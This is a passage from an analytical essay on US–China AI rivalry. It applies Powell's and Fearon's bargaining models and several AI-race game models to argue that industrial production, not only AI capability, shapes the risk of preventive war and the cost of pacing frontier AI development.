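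| | China believes AI decides | China believes production decides |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States believes AI decides** | China fears decline | Neither fears decline |
| **The United States believes production decides** | Both fear decline | The United States fears decline |

The American and Chinese governments now seem closest to the case where neither fears decline. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that a larger number of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

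This arrangement is stable as long as both sides are content to wait, but they can't both be right about the future. A sudden advance in AI could convince Beijing that it was wrong, and a sudden advance in robotics could do the same to Washington. Either would then suddenly realize that it was in decline, and in Powell's model that kind of rapid shift can lead to war.

The most dangerous case is when each side expects power to shift towards the other. Suppose both see an even chance of winning a war today, with c = 0.1 and d = 5. Each will fight if it expects its chance to fall below 0.38 and expects the other side to keep all the later savings from peace. Washington might think Chinese factories will reduce its chance to 0.3, while Beijing thinks American AI will reduce China's chance to 0.3. An American promise not to exploit its AI would not ease Washington's fear of Chinese factories.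 Sharing evidence could help, because at least one government must be wrong about which way power is moving. A government that is right about its own decline would still face the ordinary commitment problem.

Analysts disagree about how likely any of this is to end in war. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The lower estimate is more convincing because, although Fearon's argument explains how a war could start, fighting between nuclear powers would be so destructive that very few declines in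 power would justify it.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This matters a great deal if physical production determines which state is stronger, because the state with the monopoly would then know that its advantage was temporary and that a rival with more factories could overtake it soon after getting similar AI.

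Leaders' beliefs are a large part of the problem. According to the newsletter Import AI, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the RAND paper, implies that experts who teach policymakers how much AI could change the world may be raising the risk of an attack. Telling policymakers that factories also matter could make China less likely to attack but the United States somewhat more likely to.

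### Why factories could steady the race

Industrial power changes more slowly than AI. China took about two decades to reach its present share of world manufacturing, and even a fully automated economy would probably need a year or more to double. Governments bargain far more often than that, so they have many chances to adjust to the change.

Governments can also track a rival's factories more easily than its AI. A satellite can photograph a new battery plant, and trade figures give a fair idea of what a country's factories make, but nothing comparable reveals what a new AI model can do. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments don't know how far their rivals' AI has progressed.

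Satellites can't show what a factory will make next year. A plant that makes delivery drones may be able to switch to attack drones within weeks. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is very hard to limit by treaty because its civilian and military uses are so often identical. Flexible automated factories would be hard to limit for much the same reason, although inspectors could at least count them.

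An attacker would also find it hard to destroy a country's industry in one blow. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first can cause war by itself, because a government that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, no settlement is stable once striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. It is easier to imagine a first strike gaining that much against the few enormous data centres that AI needs than against millions of machines spread over a whole country.

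Even AI may be harder to destroy than it looks. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He is responding to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Mazarr objects that nobody would know when a project had come close enough, so each side would grow more paranoid about the other. A balance based on industry would not need such a threshold, because no single new factory gives a country dominance.

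The most important stabilising effect is that a country would gain less by reaching advanced AI first. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an army with swarms of excellent drones. If one country built a missile defence that worked, others could smuggle small nuclear devices into that country instead. He concludes that getting to AGI first would not give a country enough military advantage to justify panic today.

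Aschenbrenner claimed the opposite in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and "millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones" to sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them. But a country would have to build those drones first. If that took two years, the other side would have that long to notice and respond by moving its weapons or building more of them.

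*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also disputes Fearon's position. It accepts that nuclear weapons give a state time, but argues that a state without comparable AI could not use that time well enough to survive. This is a serious problem for a country such as Pakistan, but much less so for one with good open-weight models and the world's largest industry, which could use the time to build more submarines and missile launchers.

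A shift towards production could also make it easier for the leader in AI to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is weak because the gain from breaking it could be far larger than the damage to America's reputation. The people in charge may also change, or become more aggressive once they have so much power. But if rivals expect to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage, the promise only has to hold until then. A Chinese government that expects its factories to give it such an advantage would need reassurance for a few years, rather than indefinitely as it would if it believed American dominance in AI was permanent.

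### How a production race could go wrong

A country that leads in AI but not in industry has limited time to use its lead. Suppose American officials believed that their AI could disable many of China's military networks this year, that China would have equally good AI next year, and that Chinese factories would then decide any war. They would have a strong reason to demand concessions now, for example over Taiwan, while they could still back the demand with a threat. Nuclear weapons make a direct attack unlikely, but an American government under this pressure might well use sabotage, or tighten its chip controls until Beijing felt it had to respond.

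Deterrence could also become too expensive for the country with the weaker industry. Powell describes a separate route to war in which a government decides that fighting once would cost less than paying for defence indefinitely. For the same safety, the larger producer might spend 2 per cent of its income on drones while the smaller one spends 8 per cent. The smaller producer's spending would have to rise each year as its rival's automated factories grew.

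Both countries would also want to automate their arms industries as fast as possible. If the number of weapons decides wars, a government that keeps people in charge of every step may fear falling behind one that does not. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. The same pressure could do more harm in a weapons plant, where a fault or a hacker in the control software would affect machines that make weapons. A factory that can quickly change what it makes also gives the other side less warning.

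The sharpest rivalry might be over places that are sources of industrial power. Powell considers cases in which a concession makes the other side stronger, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A series of small concessions need not cause war, because each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when a single concession would change it a great deal. Control of Taiwan and its chip plants is hard to divide into small concessions, unlike a share in a cobalt mine.

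An invader that took Taiwan might gain little chip production. Fighting could wreck the plants, which also depend on foreign machines and materials and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. The invader could still deprive its rival of chips, and the United States would have more to lose than China.

Rising powers can also start wars over supplies. In Powell's and Fearon's models, a rising state should prefer to wait because its position will improve. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War and fought anyway. Japan depended on imported oil, most of it American, and attacked in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off the supply. A country whose industry is growing rapidly can also fear decline if others control the ore or fuel it needs. China is vulnerable in this way,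 and attempts to contain its industry by blocking supplies could make it less willing to wait.

### What the models assume about arriving first

How dangerous a model makes the race look depends heavily on how much it assumes the winner gains. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, present the simplest such model. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a steady pace or to accelerate. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If one accelerates while the other doesn't, the steady country has a probability x, below one half, of still arriving first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger, such as losing control of the AI. When a rival is steady, a country gains by accelerating if

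(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than the cost, mutual restraint becomes stable, as long as each country trusts the other to keep to it.

Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The table shows what one country can expect when coming second is worth 20, and when it is worth 60 because the second country can copy the AI and use it in its own factories.

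| What coming second is worth (B) | Both steady | Accelerates alone | Steady while the other accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 78 | 62 | 70 |

If second place is worth 20, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone and restraint breaks down, but if second place is worth 60, the country loses 2 and restraint can last. Good factories therefore make restraint more stable by raising the value of second place.

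But the model treats the two countries as identical. If only China has the factories, coming second may be worth 60 to China but only 20 to the United States, which would then face a rival with both AGI and more industry. The United States would accelerate, and China would do better to accelerate too, for a payoff of 70 rather than 62. Production could therefore fail to stabilize the race if only one side has it. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs among the extensions their model needs. They also note that the United States may focus more on developing frontier models, and China more on spreading their use.

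In their repeated version, AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is likely to be many rounds away and steady development pays well. With the first row's numbers, steady development has to earn about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, and 6 more if it is 50 per cent. A government that expects most of its gains to come from using AI in factories may therefore find steady development attractive.

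Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic result by assuming that the second country gets almost nothing. Suppose the first country to deploy AGI expects to gain 90, but deployment also exposes everyone to a possible catastrophe with an expected loss of 100. Deploying first is worth −10, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth −100, because the waiting country bears the same risk without the prize. Deploying is therefore better, even at a loss, and a larger catastrophe wouldn't change this, because it would reduce both payoffs equally. Tan calls such conditions the "suicide region".

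Tan proposes imposing liability or sharing the prize. If the second country received 80, waiting would be worth −20, and deploying first would be better by only 10, instead of 90. Cheap AI and capable factories would give the second country part of the prize even without a treaty. Tan's result also assumes that the rival will deploy whatever happens. Abraham and colleagues study the choice countries make before a race starts, when each can still influence the other, so a large shared risk can restrain countries in their model but not in Tan's.

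Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary the winner's advantage from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes all). They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. When the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a catastrophe doesn't have to seem as harmful for countries to be willing to pause together. In another case, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller advantage should make the laggard less tempted to race, though it might value the advantage more than the leader does if it already has the factories to exploit it.

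The usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is the belief that it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an advantage would also be a reason not to race. A race would then greatly increase the danger of a great-power war, they argue, because a rational rival would have as much reason to stop the leader as the leader has to race. If production limits the advantage, the case for racing is weaker and the danger of an attack is lower.

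People seem to act on their beliefs about first-mover advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Officials might act differently in a real crisis, but they too would have to decide before they knew how large the advantage was.

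Two recent strategies try to make it matter less who wins the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger to the expectation that whoever is first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive whatever a rival did first, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr makes a similar proposal but adds formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and its benefits to take years to appear as tested discoveries and manufactured goods.

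Both strategies suit a world in which production determines strategic power, but they also depend on production. Spare transformers, interceptors and the equipment for dispersed data centres all have to be manufactured. A country that designs excellent defences but can't make them in time will still be vulnerable to attack. Both strategies are therefore easier for China than for the United States, unless American allies supply much of the equipment.

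### Whether the AI leader can afford to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

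The obvious objection is that China would use the time to catch up. If American models are six to nine months ahead, a wait of two to three months would use up about a third of the lead, and two such waits in a year would use up about two-thirds. These estimates assume that American developers stopped completely while Chinese ones kept going.

America's larger supply of compute offsets some of this loss. Parrack estimated that a leading American company might do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that speed, if it stopped for three months a year, it would do as much research in the other nine as the Chinese company does in 17 months. If it stopped for six months, it would do slightly less than the Chinese company does in a year. Amodei's plan would stop only some of the research, since researchers could keep working with older models. But Chinese developers can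 copy some American advances instead of discovering them, so faster research doesn't guarantee a growing lead.

If physical production is the main constraint, losing a month of AI progress usually matters less. In the earlier example, where the AI leader has 100 units of intelligence and one of physical production, reducing intelligence to 80 lowers output by only about 0.25 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1.33, the same reduction lowers it by about 16 per cent. People who think factories are scarce should therefore worry least about slowing AI development, at least for economic output.

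The exception is a delay in the AI that runs robots and builds factories, which would set a country back much further once an industrial explosion had begun than before. If robot installations grow by about 7 per cent a year, as currently forecast, a three-month delay leaves a country less than 2 per cent behind where it would have been. If automated factories were already doubling every year, the same delay would leave it with 16 per cent fewer factories than it would have had. The leader might then lose its best chance to overcome its industrial weakness, while a rival that had not waited would keep its gain.

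This is an argument for pacing early and for defining carefully what the rules cover. Amodei's proposed wait applies to using a new model to develop its successor, so it would not stop a manufacturer from using existing models to plan a plant or train electricians. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries compete over the long run for the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that spends three months making its factories better at using AI could do better than one that spends them training a slightly better model.

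The military risk of waiting is harder to dismiss, because factories are no substitute for better AI in cyber warfare and code-breaking. If Washington believed that its industrial position would get worse every year, it might see its AI lead as the only thing maintaining the balance of power and refuse to give up any of it. A belief that strategic power depends on production could thus make pacing AI development less costly for the economy but harder for the Pentagon to accept.

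An agreement covering both countries would avoid most of these drawbacks. China could accept limits on frontier training in return for access to chips for its factories, while the United States could ask for a dependable supply of magnets. Both would need a way to check compliance. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint fails in every version of their analysis if a country believes that its rival will accelerate. Brundage suggests that, because a chip can do only so many calculations a second, inspectors could account for how a country uses its computing power and keep the unexplained remainder small.

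Without such an agreement, pacing would give rivals time, but the United States could use the same months to build power lines, magnet plants and drone factories. That would reduce the fear of decline that makes it tempting to use an AI lead. So far, though, American spending on factory construction has been falling.
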